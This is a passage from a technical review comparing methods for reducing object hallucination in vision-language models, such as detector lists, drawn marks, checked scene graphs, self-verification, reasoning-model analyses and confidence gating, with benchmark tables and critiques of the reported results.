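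LLaVA-1.5's gain fell from 7.2 points to 4.4 when the detector was replaced with OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary detector that can search for any object named in words. But OWL-ViT is also less accurate on MSCOCO. YOLOS-tiny, a small detector with fixed MSCOCO labels and about the same accuracy as OWL-ViT, gave a gain of 3.9 points. The fixed label set therefore had no advantage of its own once the detectors were about equally accurate. The gain depended on how well the detector found MSCOCO's kinds of object, which are also the ones POPE asks about.

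The gain also held on questions from Objects365, a collection with 365 kinds of object, where LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 66.2% to 73.5%, as much as on POPE. However, Objects365 includes most of MSCOCO's kinds, and Li and colleagues don't report separate results for objects that DETR can't name. The list never includes those objects, so a model that relies on it would always say they are absent. In the overall accuracy, its correct answers about absent objects could hide its wrong answers about present ones.

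Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, use OWL-ViT in another way, to check a claim about an object instead of writing a list. A single detection score is unreliable because it changes with the wording of the search, and a patch of background can score highly by accident. They therefore search for each object with four phrasings, such as "cup" and "a photo of cup", and calculate

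support = √(average detection score × agreement on location)

Agreement is high when the four searches point to the same region and that region clearly beats the next candidate. For a yes/no question, the result shifts the model's preference between "yes" and "no". For a description, a program removes objects with too little support.

Averaged over three image collections, the check raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on adversarial questions from 79.91% to 83.08% but lowered it on random ones from 90.33% to 88.54%. The reported accuracy and F1 imply that, on adversarial questions, the rate of wrongly answering yes about absent objects fell from about 31% to 14%, while the rate of missing real objects roughly doubled, from 10% to 20%. The model had fewer wrong yes answers to correct on random questions, so the extra misses outweighed the corrections. The share of descriptions with at least one invented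 object fell from 49.4% to 32.8%. An open-vocabulary detector avoids the limits of a fixed label set, but it also rejects many real objects.

### Marks drawn on the image

A program can mark objects on the picture instead of describing them in text. This keeps the information next to the part of the image it refers to and leaves no text for the model to follow in place of the image. *Black-Box Visual Prompt Engineering for Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Woo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first locates the objects with a separate model, SAM 2. A small "router" network then selects how to mark them, for example with boxes, circles or arrows, or leaves the picture unmarked.

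To train the router, the researchers asked the vision-language model about present and absent objects in differently marked versions of each picture. The router learned to predict which version would lead the model to answer the most questions correctly. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works with commercial models.

| POPE accuracy, adversarial questions (%) | No marks | Random type of mark | Router's choice | Best type for each image |
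|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 79.73 | 79.56 | 81.33 | 85.62 |
| InstructBLIP | 80.73 | 79.87 | 81.23 | 85.72 |
| GPT-4o | 85.50 | 84.49 | 86.00 | 91.90 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 77.13 | 75.90 | 78.00 | 83.53 |

The router's gains were small, and all four models did worse with a randomly chosen type of mark than with no mark. The scores in the last column are based on choosing the mark after checking which answers were right, so they include lucky guesses and are not a realistic target.

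GPT-4o's gain came from missing fewer objects. Its miss rate fell from 23.5% to 21.3%, while its false-yes rate rose from 5.5% to 6.7%. Self-made descriptions had the opposite effect on POPE, perhaps because a mark draws attention to an object that is present but gives no information about absent ones.

Marks helped more with descriptions. The share of descriptions containing an invented object fell from 62.8% to 46.3% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 44.9% to 32.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o, again as a judge, rated LLaVA-1.5's descriptions as slightly more detailed with marks, so the improvement probably doesn't come just from writing less.

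These marks show where objects are but not how they are related. *Graph-of-Mark* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) draws a scene graph on the picture. Three detectors find the objects, and another model estimates depth. Simple rules then derive the spatial relations. For example, if two objects' positions differ mainly vertically, one is "above" the other. A filter keeps the objects and relations that matter for the question, and a program colors and labels each object and draws arrows between them. In the desk photograph, an arrow from the white cup to the books might read "above". The rules can't produce relations such as "holding" or "riding".

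Frisoni and colleagues measured accuracy on general questions about images, not hallucination. Their comparison includes Set-of-Mark, an earlier method that numbers the objects but doesn't connect them.

| Accuracy (%) | Plain image | Numbered objects | Graph with named objects and relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, GQA | 56.2 | 56.9 | 63.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, VQAv2 | 59.9 | 59.0 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GQA | 61.6 | 61.8 | 63.8 |
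| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VQAv2 | 73.8 | 68.6 | 80.5 |

Numbering the objects hardly helped and sometimes hurt, so most of the benefit seems to come from naming the objects and showing their relations. With Gemma-3, drawn graphs scored up to 10 points higher than the same kind of graph written as text, and using both was slightly better still. Graphs with 3 to 10 objects and 4 to 16 relations worked best, while larger ones cluttered the picture. Preparing an image took 1.13 seconds on average. No one has yet tested whether drawn relations also prevent false claims about relations.

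### Checking a self-made scene graph

A checker can also correct an inventory that the model wrote. Wu, Fei and colleagues (2024), in *Combating Multimodal LLM Hallucination via Bottom-Up Holistic Reasoning*, built a six-step method around this idea:

1. The model writes a question-conditioned scene graph in JSON, much as in Compositional Chain-of-Thought.
2. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, searches for each object and for each object with its attributes, such as "blue hat". Another model, BLIP, scores how well each relation matches the part of the image that contains both objects. Entries that fail are removed.
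3. The model compares the question with the checked graph. If the question mentions a cat and there is no cat, the model rewrites the question and notes the conflict.
4. If the graph isn't enough to answer the question, the model lists the general knowledge it needs.
5. The model checks that knowledge against web search results.
6. The model answers using the image, the checked graph and any confirmed knowledge.

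On POPE's adversarial questions, accuracy rose from 84.1% to 91.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 82.7% to 94.2% for GPT-4V. GPT-4V's false-yes rate fell from 13.4% to 1.1%, and its miss rate from 21.2% to 10.5%. Unchecked descriptions did not reduce both kinds of error.

Wu and colleagues' ablation is more useful here because it compares a checked graph with an unchecked one. They ran it with LLaVA-1.5 on deliberately misleading questions from PhD, a hallucination test.

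| Accuracy on misleading questions (%) | Objects | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 22.5 | 11.8 |
| Other steps, no graph | 26.6 | 15.3 |
| Other steps, unchecked graph | 27.6 | 17.3 |
| All steps, checked graph | 35.4 | 24.3 |
| All steps except the question check | 24.1 | 14.1 |

The unchecked graph added only one or two points, and checking it added another seven or eight. This is the clearest evidence that errors in a model's own inventory cancel much of its benefit. But removing the question check lowered the score even more, so an accurate graph wasn't enough when the question contained a falsehood. Checking may also help less on ordinary questions, which the ablation leaves out.

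Some of the other results are unreliable. On AMBER, the method appears to reduce invented objects in descriptions and increase coverage, but two of the other description scores are identical to two decimal places for all three models, which suggests a copying error. On WHOOPS!, the full method scores ten points higher in the ablation than in the main results.

The check in step 2 can only remove entries, so it can't add objects that the model left out of its graph, which the detector never searches for. It also removes correct entries when the detector misses a small object.

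### Having the model check itself

Region-aware Chain-of-Verification needs no detector. Xie, Tonioni and colleagues (2026), in *R-CoV*, have the model look again at each object it has mentioned, in six steps:

1. The model answers the question as usual.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5, lists the objects in the answer.
3. The vision-language model gives coordinates for a box around each object.
4. A program draws the box in red on the image, and the model describes that region seven times.
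5. GPT-3.5 checks whether each description mentions the object.
6. GPT-3.5 rewrites the answer to agree with the results.

Step 4 leaves the object's name out when it asks the model to describe the boxed region, so the question can't prompt the model to repeat its error. If the model claims to see a handbag, for example, the handbag's box may surround a hand, and the model no longer mentions a handbag when it describes that region. The method treats an object as hallucinated if fewer than a tenth of the descriptions mention it, which with seven descriptions means that none do. Stricter rules did worse because they rejected too many real objects.

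Xie and colleagues used only 300 POPE questions from each of the three groups. Their accuracy and F1 scores make it possible to work out the exact number of errors:

| Wrong answers to 900 questions | Invented objects, direct | Invented objects, checked | Missed objects, direct | Missed objects, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87 | 21 | 30 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 | 14 | 120 | 94 |

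On POPE, the total number of errors fell from 117 to 76 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 124 to 108 for Qwen2.5-VL, the newer model. LLaVA-1.5 reported far fewer nonexistent objects but missed more real ones. Qwen2.5-VL had reported almost no nonexistent objects before the check. With the check, it missed fewer real objects but reported ten more nonexistent ones, although Xie and colleagues present the method as a way to stop models from doing this.

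It reduced the share of Qwen2.5-VL's descriptions with an invented object from 42% to 30%. F1, which also increases with the number of real objects mentioned, rose from 73.0 to 74.4. For LLaVA-1.5, the share with an invented object fell from 52% to 30%. Every such percentage in the paper is an even whole number, which suggests a test of only about 50 images.

The gain depended on showing the region in context. With LLaVA-1.5, drawing the box on the full image gave an average POPE accuracy of 91.56%, but cropping the image to the box gave only 83.89%, below the 87.00% for direct answers. LLaVA-1.5 still reached 89.89% when it did all the text processing itself instead of using GPT-3.5. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers compared the settings on POPE, which they also used for the main results.

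### Cost and gain compared with an unchecked inventory

Most of these methods were tested on LLaVA-1.5, the only model they have in common. The first row shows Huo and colleagues' test of Visual Description Grounded Decoding, which relies on the model's own unchecked description.

| Method | Accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions (%) | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked self-made description | 79.1 → 79.4 | About twice the time per response |
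| Marks chosen by a router | 79.7 → 81.3 | 50% more time per token |
| Open-vocabulary check | 79.9 → 83.1 | Four detector searches per object |
| Region-aware Chain-of-Verification | 83.3 → 88.7 | 18 model calls instead of one, for one object |
| Checked scene graph | 84.1 → 91.2 | Three to six model calls, two vision models and sometimes a web search |
| Detector's list | 80.2 → 87.4 | One detector run and 17% fewer tokens per second |

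The starting scores and samples of questions differ, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little. But every method that used a detector or checked the image a second time did better than the unchecked description. The detector's list gave the largest gain and needed little extra computation, though it was measured on the test that suits it best.

Self-checking is by far the slowest method. Each object takes one call for its coordinates, seven for the descriptions and seven for the checks, on top of three calls for the whole answer, so a description that mentions ten objects would need 153 calls. Xie and colleagues report that the method needs about 13 seconds per question before it beats the plain model. An unchecked inventory takes only one or two calls and remains the easiest option to set up, but it gave almost no improvement on this test.

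There are fewer options for correcting attributes and relations than for correcting objects. A detector's list contains no colors or states, and using RelTR's triplets changed scores by anywhere from −0.4 to +12.4 points. Checking a graph that the model made itself covers objects, attributes and relations, but the only ablation that isolates the check tested a single model, from 2023.

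## Models that already reason before they answer

Most current models write a chain of thought even when the prompt doesn't ask for one, and the chain usually describes parts of the image. Asking such a model to list objects, attributes and relations first therefore mostly changes the order and form of what it would have written anyway. Studies of how reasoning models go wrong are better evidence of how this request affects them than the larger loss of Li and Zhang's reasoning-tuned Qwen model, which may not have reasoned at all.

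### Whether reasoning models hallucinate more

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight reasoning models with the ordinary 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. All eight did worse overall on five tests of perception and hallucination. Models trained only by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, declined less than models that had first learned to imitate written reasoning. The researchers did not retrain any models themselves, so differences in training data may explain part of these results.

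Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, saw the same decline on AMBER, where the reasoning models R1-Onevision and MM-Eureka scored below Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But the decline is not universal. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Thinking*, tested five reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and one of them beat the original on POPE:

| | POPE (%) | Visual mathematics, average of four tests (%) |
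|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.65 | 37.03 |
| GThinker | 88.38 | 41.17 |
| MMR1 | 85.78 | 40.29 |
| WeThink | 84.90 | 43.37 |
| R1-OneVision | 82.11 | 34.68 |
| OpenVLThinker | 80.82 | 41.37 |

GThinker improved on both mathematics and POPE, while R1-OneVision got worse on both, so better mathematics did not require worse POPE scores. The type of training seems to matter more than whether the model reasons.

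Fang and colleagues' accuracy and F1 figures for three reasoning models on POPE's adversarial questions imply that the models said "yes" to only 2% to 3% of the absent objects but missed about 30% of the present ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is not a reasoning model, had much the same bias toward "no" in Xie and colleagues' test. Self-made descriptions pushed models further toward "no" on POPE, which is the wrong direction for models that already miss many present objects.

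### Where in the chain the false claims arise

Fang and colleagues had MM-Eureka and R1-Onevision describe images, then used CHAIR to score the reasoning chain and the final description separately. The description almost never mentioned an invented object unless the chain had mentioned one, in which case most descriptions did too. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (Ma, Suo and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation above 0.96 between the hallucination rates in R1-Onevision's chains and in its answers. Less than 4% of the answer tokens' attention went to the image.

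Both papers conclude that errors spread from the chain to the answer. That is likely, given how readily models copy false text, but these measurements don't prove it. A confusing picture could cause the same mistake in both the chain and the answer, especially when the answer is a second description of the picture.

Changing the chain is a better test. Fang and colleagues had a stronger model, Qwen3-VL, correct the false statements in five models' chains. They then trained each model to prefer the corrected chains over three kinds of worse ones: its original chains, chains it wrote with part of the image masked, and chains it wrote when told to rely on its expectations. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell by 1.7 to 5.4 percentage points across the five models. Orsta-R1 improved the most, from 40.7% to 35.3%. Its share was 37.3% without the part of the training that targeted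 only the chain, and 39.7% without the part that targeted the chain and answer together. Better chains therefore helped, but they were not the main source of the gain.

On POPE, the training that corrected the chain cut the three models' rate of missed objects by four to six percentage points and raised their false-yes rate by about one point.

Ma and colleagues looked for where errors occur in R1-Onevision's reasoning. They divided it into normal steps and "divergent thinking", in which the model relies on associations instead of the image. In the desk photograph, "a closed laptop lies on the desk" would be a normal step, and "someone works here, so there is probably a phone nearby" would be divergent. GPT-5 did the initial labelling and three people checked it. The hallucination rate was about five times higher in divergent steps than in normal ones.

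The comparison may be partly circular. A sentence about a phone that isn't in the picture looks like association because the phone isn't there, so the labels could depend on the errors they are supposed to explain.

To find such steps automatically, Ma and colleagues defined a score called visual entropy. For a candidate word *w* and an image with *m* visual tokens,

E(*w*) = −Σᵢ pᵢ(*w*) log pᵢ(*w*) / log *m*

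where pᵢ(*w*) is the probability of *w* when the model's output layer reads the internal state at visual token *i*. The score is meant to be high when no particular part of the image supports the word. It works that way only if the values pᵢ(*w*) are first rescaled to add up to one, as the stated range of 0 to 1 implies. Without rescaling, a word with almost no support anywhere would score close to zero.

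When the score exceeds 0.5, the method multiplies each word's probability by e^(−αE), which makes poorly supported words less likely. With PixelReasoner-7B, this gave the following results:

| Where the method intervened | Descriptions with an invented object (%) | MathVista accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 22.0 | 62.6 |
| Normal steps only | 21.8 | 62.7 |
| The whole chain | 16.1 | 61.4 |
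| Divergent steps only | 15.4 | 64.0 |

Nearly all the benefit came from high-scoring steps. This is stronger evidence than the labels, and it gives some reason to limit an inventory to visible things. But the method changes decoding, and Ma and colleagues did not test whether asking for a plain list would keep a model from drifting into associations.

### Errors of seeing and errors of reasoning

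An inventory can only help with a mistake if the model can see what it got wrong. Liu and colleagues give examples of two kinds of failure, but don't count how often each occurs. In one, a reasoning model makes a perception error, counting four people as three. In the other, the model drifts from what it saw early in the reasoning chain and answers from its expectations. They also found that the best chain length depended on the task, and that an empty chain made the models worse even at perception, so suppressing the reasoning doesn't fix the problem.

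Wu and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for perception errors in Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning on three sets of visual mathematics problems. Haiku attributed 86.9% of the wrong answers to such errors. In their example, the model rechecks the image while reasoning and repeats its mistake. If that model listed objects, attributes and relations before answering, the list would probably contain the mistake too.

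A judge that reads a faulty chain may blame the first error it finds, even if the model would have failed anyway. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, avoid this by changing one ability at a time. They collect the questions that a model gets wrong and measure two things:

- Perceptual headroom is the share of these questions that the model gets right with an image description by a stronger model.
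- Reasoning headroom is the share that a stronger model gets right from the weaker model's own description. The stronger model must also be able to answer from the image.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Luna were the stronger models. No model saw the question before describing the image. The two shares can overlap because either kind of help may be enough to correct an answer.

| Share of wrong answers corrected (%) | HallusionBench, better description | HallusionBench, better reasoner | MMMU, better description | MMMU, better reasoner |
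|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 73 | 55 | 41 | 64 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 62 | 42 | 46 | 57 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 58 | 30 | 51 | 52 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68 | 39 | 47 | 54 |

On HallusionBench, better descriptions corrected more answers than better reasoning did for every model, whereas better reasoning corrected more on MMMU, which tests college-level subjects. This suggests that HallusionBench at least partly tests visual perception.

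The size of the HallusionBench gap is less reliable. Each question had four chances to count as a perception error, because the model tried two descriptions with and without the image, but only two chances to count as a reasoning error. On yes/no questions, almost any change can turn a wrong answer into a right one, and there was no control in which the model simply answered again. The sample was only 200 questions per benchmark, and the percentages cover only the wrong answers among them.

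### A perception step by prompting and by training

The most useful experiment for prompt writers is in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026). They told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to alternate between reasoning and "recognition" blocks, and to use the recognition blocks to list the exact image details it was relying on. This is close to asking the model to list the details relevant to the question and add to the list as it reasons. They tried the prompt alone and also trained the model to use the format.

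| Accuracy (%) | Original model | Prompt alone | Trained, reward for the answer | Trained, extra reward for perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small details) | 71.4 | 68.3 | 79.7 | 86.6 |
| HRBench (high-resolution images) | 69.2 | 66.5 | 70.1 | 74.2 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 80.7 | 78.1 | 82.3 | 87.0 |
| MMMU | 54.3 | 49.9 | 55.3 | 54.8 |
| MathVista | 68.2 | 65.7 | 74.4 | 73.8 |

The prompt alone lowered accuracy on eight of the nine benchmarks, by 1.4 to 4.4 points. Wang and colleagues think the model was not used to the format. The prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the recognition blocks may not have caused the whole drop. After training, the model using the same format scored higher than the original model on all nine. These benchmarks measure general accuracy, not hallucination, but the results show that a format can work well after training even if it works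 poorly as a prompt alone.

The perception reward comes from a "blindfolded reasoner", a language model that receives the question and the recognition text but not the image. The text is rewarded if this model answers correctly. When the final answer is wrong, the recognition text receives little of the penalty if the blindfolded reasoner answered correctly, and a larger penalty if it didn't. In a check on 979 examples, the reasoner's results matched human judgments of whether the text was sufficient 86% of the time.

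Text that is sufficient to answer the question can still contain false statements. The reward doesn't penalize an invented lamp if the question is about the cup, and a recognition block could also pass by just stating the answer. In the table, the reward improved perception scores by four to seven points but did not improve scores on MMMU or MathVista.

In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write a full caption, then its reasoning, then the answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model had learned to take shortcuts, writing short, uninformative reasoning that was good enough for easy questions but failed on harder ones. The researchers also rewarded captions that let the model's language component answer the question from the caption alone. The trained model beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several general reasoning benchmarks, but these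 don't measure hallucination.

Wu and colleagues did test for hallucination, using POPE, which measures false claims about whether objects are present. They trained perception before reasoning, using questions that models had answered correctly from a caption but wrongly from the image. After all the stages, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 70.9% to 74.5% on RealWorldQA, a test on everyday photographs, and from 50.9% to 56.1% on the mathematics test We-Math. The training clearly improved perception but made no real difference to POPE scores, which went from 88.11% to 87.88% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 86.65% to 86.84% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

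### Training on corrupted scene graphs

*SceneAlign* trains a model to base its reasoning on a scene graph by showing it what reasoning from a wrong graph looks like. GPT-4o first writes a graph for an image and a question. The model then writes good reasoning from the image and that graph. A program corrupts the parts of the graph that the reasoning used, in four ways:

- Swapping reverses a relation, so "books, on, laptop" becomes "laptop, on, books".
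- Replacing puts another object from the scene in the place of an important one, such as the coat for the laptop.
- Shortening deletes something important, such as the empty cup.
- "Overthinking" adds a detail that the question doesn't need, such as the window behind the desk.

The model writes bad reasoning from each corrupted graph. The program keeps graphs that share between 30% and 70% of their content with the correct one, so that the errors are neither trivial nor absurd, and picks three varied examples per question. Training then minimizes

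loss = −log σ( β [ log (p(good) / p₀(good)) − log (p(bad) / p₀(bad)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model now gives to a piece of reasoning, p₀ is that probability before training, σ is the logistic function, and β controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls as good reasoning becomes more likely relative to bad reasoning.

| HallusionBench accuracy (%) | Before training | Trained on good reasoning only | Full method |
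|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 34.28 | 53.28 | 58.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 57.65 | 62.10 | 65.35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.31 | 60.34 | 62.88 |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.58 | 57.84 | 61.72 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 26.81 | 39.35 | 46.89 |

Contrasting good reasoning with bad added 2.5 to 7.5 points over training on the good examples alone. The larger gains over the untrained models are doubtful. HallusionBench has yes/no questions, so the untrained models' scores of 34% and 27% are far below chance. The scoring program probably couldn't read many of their answers, in which case learning the expected answer format would look like a drop in hallucination. Li and Zhang measured 66.71% for InternVL3-8B without additional training, higher than its score here after the full method.

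The good and bad reasoning chains differ in more than their graphs. The model is given the image and the correct answer when it writes the good chains, but neither when it writes the bad ones, so it may partly learn to prefer chains that end in the right answer. In one of the paper's examples, though, the bad "overthinking" chain correctly concludes that a man is inspecting a motorcycle.

*SceneAlign* does not include a comparison with a model that is only prompted to write a scene graph, so its gain over prompting alone is unknown. SEEDBench's image questions allow a rough estimate. *SceneAlign* gained 0.7 to 3.0 points on them, and Mitra and colleagues' prompt gained 1.5 points with the older LLaVA-1.5-13B. Training on graphs had almost no effect on GQA, where one would most expect it to, because GQA's questions about objects and relations are closest to what a scene graph contains. The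 five models' GQA scores changed by between −0.4 and +0.6 points.

### Larger models

Yang and colleagues also tested how much a model's score drops when it must answer from its own description instead of the image. The prompt asked for every object, color, number and spatial relationship, and the models reasoned before answering both with the image and with only the description. The four models lost only 0.1 to 3.4 points on average across the benchmarks. LLaVA-1.5-13B lost 26 points when Mitra and colleagues had it answer from its scene graph alone.

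Newer models can apparently put most of what they use from an image into words. This weakens the case for using an inventory to recover unused detail, because the description and the direct answer seem to draw on nearly the same information. However, some of the benchmarks include questions that a model can answer without much detail from the image, and the experiment measured accuracy rather than hallucination. It also had no condition in which the model had both the image and its own description, as it would with an inventory prompt.

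Gemma-3, with 27 billion parameters, is small next to the leading commercial models, and the other findings come from even smaller models. The evidence that reasoning training increases hallucination comes from open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, nearly all from the Qwen family. The fivefold difference between divergent and normal steps and the loss from prompting for recognition blocks both come from one 7B model. *SceneAlign*'s largest model has 8 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Luna only help weaker models in these experiments, so the results don't show whether an inventory would improve the helpers' own answers.

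## When to ask for an inventory and when to skip it

Describing the image first corrects some answers but makes others wrong, so a rule for when to use a description could work better than always or never using one. Researchers have tested two such rules that need no extra training. One sets how far to trust the model's own description, and the other sets when to tell the model to check the image. Both use the model's probabilities or internal activity, which most users can't see, so someone who can only write prompts has to approximate the rules.

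### The GEASS gate

Li and Zhang designed their method, GEASS, around their finding that a description helps when it covers the question. The model answers twice, once from the image alone and once with its own free-prose description added. GEASS then calculates three quantities:

- *c* is the probability of the model's top answer from the image alone.
- *r* is the share of the model's uncertainty that the description removes.
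- *a* is 1 if the two top answers agree and 0 if they differ.

Uncertainty here means entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when the probability is spread evenly. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

*r* = (H without description − H with description) / H without description

Two weights follow from these quantities. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and the settings that Li and Zhang chose,

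gate = σ(−10 × (*c* − 0.5))

trust = σ(5*r* − 2 × (1 − *a*) × *c*)

new score = direct score + gate × trust × (score with description − direct score)

The scores are the raw values that the model converts into probabilities. The gate is nearly closed when the direct answer has a high probability. Trust in the description increases as the description removes more uncertainty, and it decreases when the description would change the direct answer, especially if that answer had a high probability.

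Suppose a user asks whether the cup beside the laptop is empty, and the correct answer is "yes". From the image alone, the model gives "no" a probability of 0.55 and "yes" 0.45. The model's description of the image mentions an empty blue cup lying on its side. Adding that description raises the probability of "yes" to 0.95.

1. The direct confidence *c* is 0.55, so the gate is σ(−0.5) = 0.38.
2. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.20, so *r* is 0.71.
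3. The two answers differ, so trust is σ(5 × 0.71 − 2 × 0.55) = σ(2.45) = 0.92.
4. The product is 0.35, so the scores move 35% of the way toward those with the description. "Yes" ends up with a probability of 0.71.

If the model had initially given "no" a probability of 0.90, the gate would have been only 0.02, and the same description would have changed almost nothing. A 40% drop in entropy only brings trust to one half, and the gate for a fully confident answer is then below 0.01, though Li and Zhang write that such a drop is enough to overturn that answer. The formulas imply that, on a yes/no question, a description that makes the model 95% sure of the opposite answer can overturn the direct answer only if the direct answer's probability was below about 65%.

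On GD-Probe, the average *r* was between 0.36 and 0.43 when the description covered the question and close to zero when it didn't. The average *c* was 0.55 to 0.60 on scene questions and 0.79 to 0.85 on small details, so the gate mostly excludes the description where it does harm. However, the four models averaged about 82% confidence on the details and got only 70.8% right, so the gate also keeps many confident wrong answers.

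### What the gate gained

| Accuracy (%) | Direct answer | Description always added | GEASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench, InternVL3-8B | 66.71 | 59.88 | 68.87 |
| HallusionBench, reasoning-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.19 | 51.31 | 64.77 |
| GD-Probe, scene questions | 65.4 | 70.1 | 69.9 |
| GD-Probe, detail questions | 70.8 | 63.2 | 71.2 |

GEASS kept nearly all of the gain on scenes and removed the loss on details. On HallusionBench's 1,129 questions, InternVL3 got about 24 more right with GEASS than when answering directly, and Qwen got about 40 more. These gains are much smaller than the losses it avoided, so GEASS helps mostly by ignoring descriptions that would have made answers worse.

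POPE accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and image collection, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Judging from the accuracy and recall figures, the false-yes rate fell by about two points on average, while the miss rate hardly changed. Always adding the description had raised the miss rate by about three points. Some of the F1 scores are again inconsistent with the other figures, so the size of the improvement is approximate.

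Li and Zhang removed one part of the method at a time, using the reasoning-tuned Qwen model:

| | POPE, F1 | HallusionBench, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 85.15 | 61.19 |
| Full method | 86.68 | 64.77 |
| No gate | 85.43 | 64.13 |
| No measure of removed uncertainty | 86.02 | 60.84 |
| No penalty for changing the answer | 86.21 | 63.94 |
| Same penalty at every confidence level | 86.34 | 62.71 |

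The gate mattered most on POPE, where the models' confidence is usually high. On HallusionBench, removing it lowered the score by only 0.6 points, while ignoring *r* lowered it by 3.9, to slightly below the score with no description. Asking for a description only when the model's confidence seems low may therefore not be enough. The method also needs some sign that the description is relevant.

Li and Zhang used the same two tests to help choose the settings and left several alternative values untested, so the reported gains may be slightly optimistic. GEASS takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary decoding. Part of that computation generates the description, which can be reused for every question about the same image. The experiments took each answer from a single token, so they don't show whether the method works for longer answers.

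GEASS cannot verify whether a description is true. Suppose the user had asked whether there is a phone on the desk, and the model had correctly favored "no" at 0.55. If its description invents a phone and raises "yes" to 0.95, the numbers match the example, and GEASS changes the right answer to a wrong one. Li and Zhang acknowledge that the method depends on false entries being much rarer than omissions. That assumption would be less safe for a question-conditioned inventory, which has few omissions. Li and Zhang suggest adding a check of individual objects, which a detector could provide.

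### Telling the model to check only some answers

*Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and Yu, 2026) studied a prompt that tells the model to check mentally that it can see the object, and to answer "yes" only if the object is clearly visible. The paper did not test inventories. The models could write at most ten tokens, so the prompt changed how they answered without adding any written observations.

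They counted fixes and breaks for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE when every question came with this prompt:

| POPE questions | Fixes | Breaks | Change in share of "yes" answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (2,910) | 88 | 89 | −6.4 |
| Popular (3,000) | 113 | 91 | −5.4 |
| Adversarial (3,000) | 198 | 92 | −8.8 |

The prompt broke about 90 right answers in each group, but the number of wrong answers it fixed more than doubled on the harder questions because the model had more of them to correct. On the adversarial questions, precision and recall imply that LLaVA got about 80% right without the prompt. The prompt fixed roughly a third of the wrong answers and broke about 4% of the right ones. At those rates, it stops raising accuracy once a model is already right about 89% of the time. LLaVA was close to that level on the random questions, where the prompt fixed about as many answers as it broke.

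Much of the effect came from the model answering "no" more often. On adversarial questions, the false-yes rate fell from about 30% to 19%, while the miss rate rose from 10% to 16%. The prompt also reduced attention to the image in 29 of LLaVA's 32 layers, even though it asked the model to look more carefully. Huang and colleagues compared it with a "neutral" prompt to isolate the effect of asking for verification, but that prompt was hardly neutral because it told the model to mention only visible things and leave out anything uncertain.

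Their selective version measures the model's uncertainty before it answers and adds the prompt only when uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which they set using 910 of the random questions. For LLaVA, they measured how widely attention was spread in one layer. That measure was no better than chance for InstructBLIP, so they used the probability of the model's most likely first token. They also shortened InstructBLIP's prompt to "Be careful."

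| F1 on POPE (%) | No extra prompt | Always prompted | Selectively prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 89.6 | 88.9 | 89.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, popular | 86.4 | 86.2 | 86.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 81.0 | 82.7 | 81.2 |
| InstructBLIP, random | 88.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| InstructBLIP, popular | 83.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 |
| InstructBLIP, adversarial | 81.8 | 81.8 | 82.6 |

For LLaVA, the selective version added the prompt to only 5% to 7% of questions and scored barely higher than never using the prompt. On adversarial questions, always prompting was clearly better, and scores rose as the share of prompted questions grew. InstructBLIP gained more from the selective version, up to 1.3 points, with the prompt added to 10% to 14% of questions.

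A perfect rule, one that kept every correction the prompt made and avoided every new error, would have raised LLaVA's F1 by 2.8 to 5.2 points, about ten times the actual gain or more. That rule is unattainable because it requires knowing the right answers. The real signal was weak. Given one question whose answer the prompt would change and one whose answer it wouldn't, it ranked them correctly only 60% to 67% of the time. Even if it had predicted every change, it wouldn't have shown whether the change corrected an answer or introduced an error.

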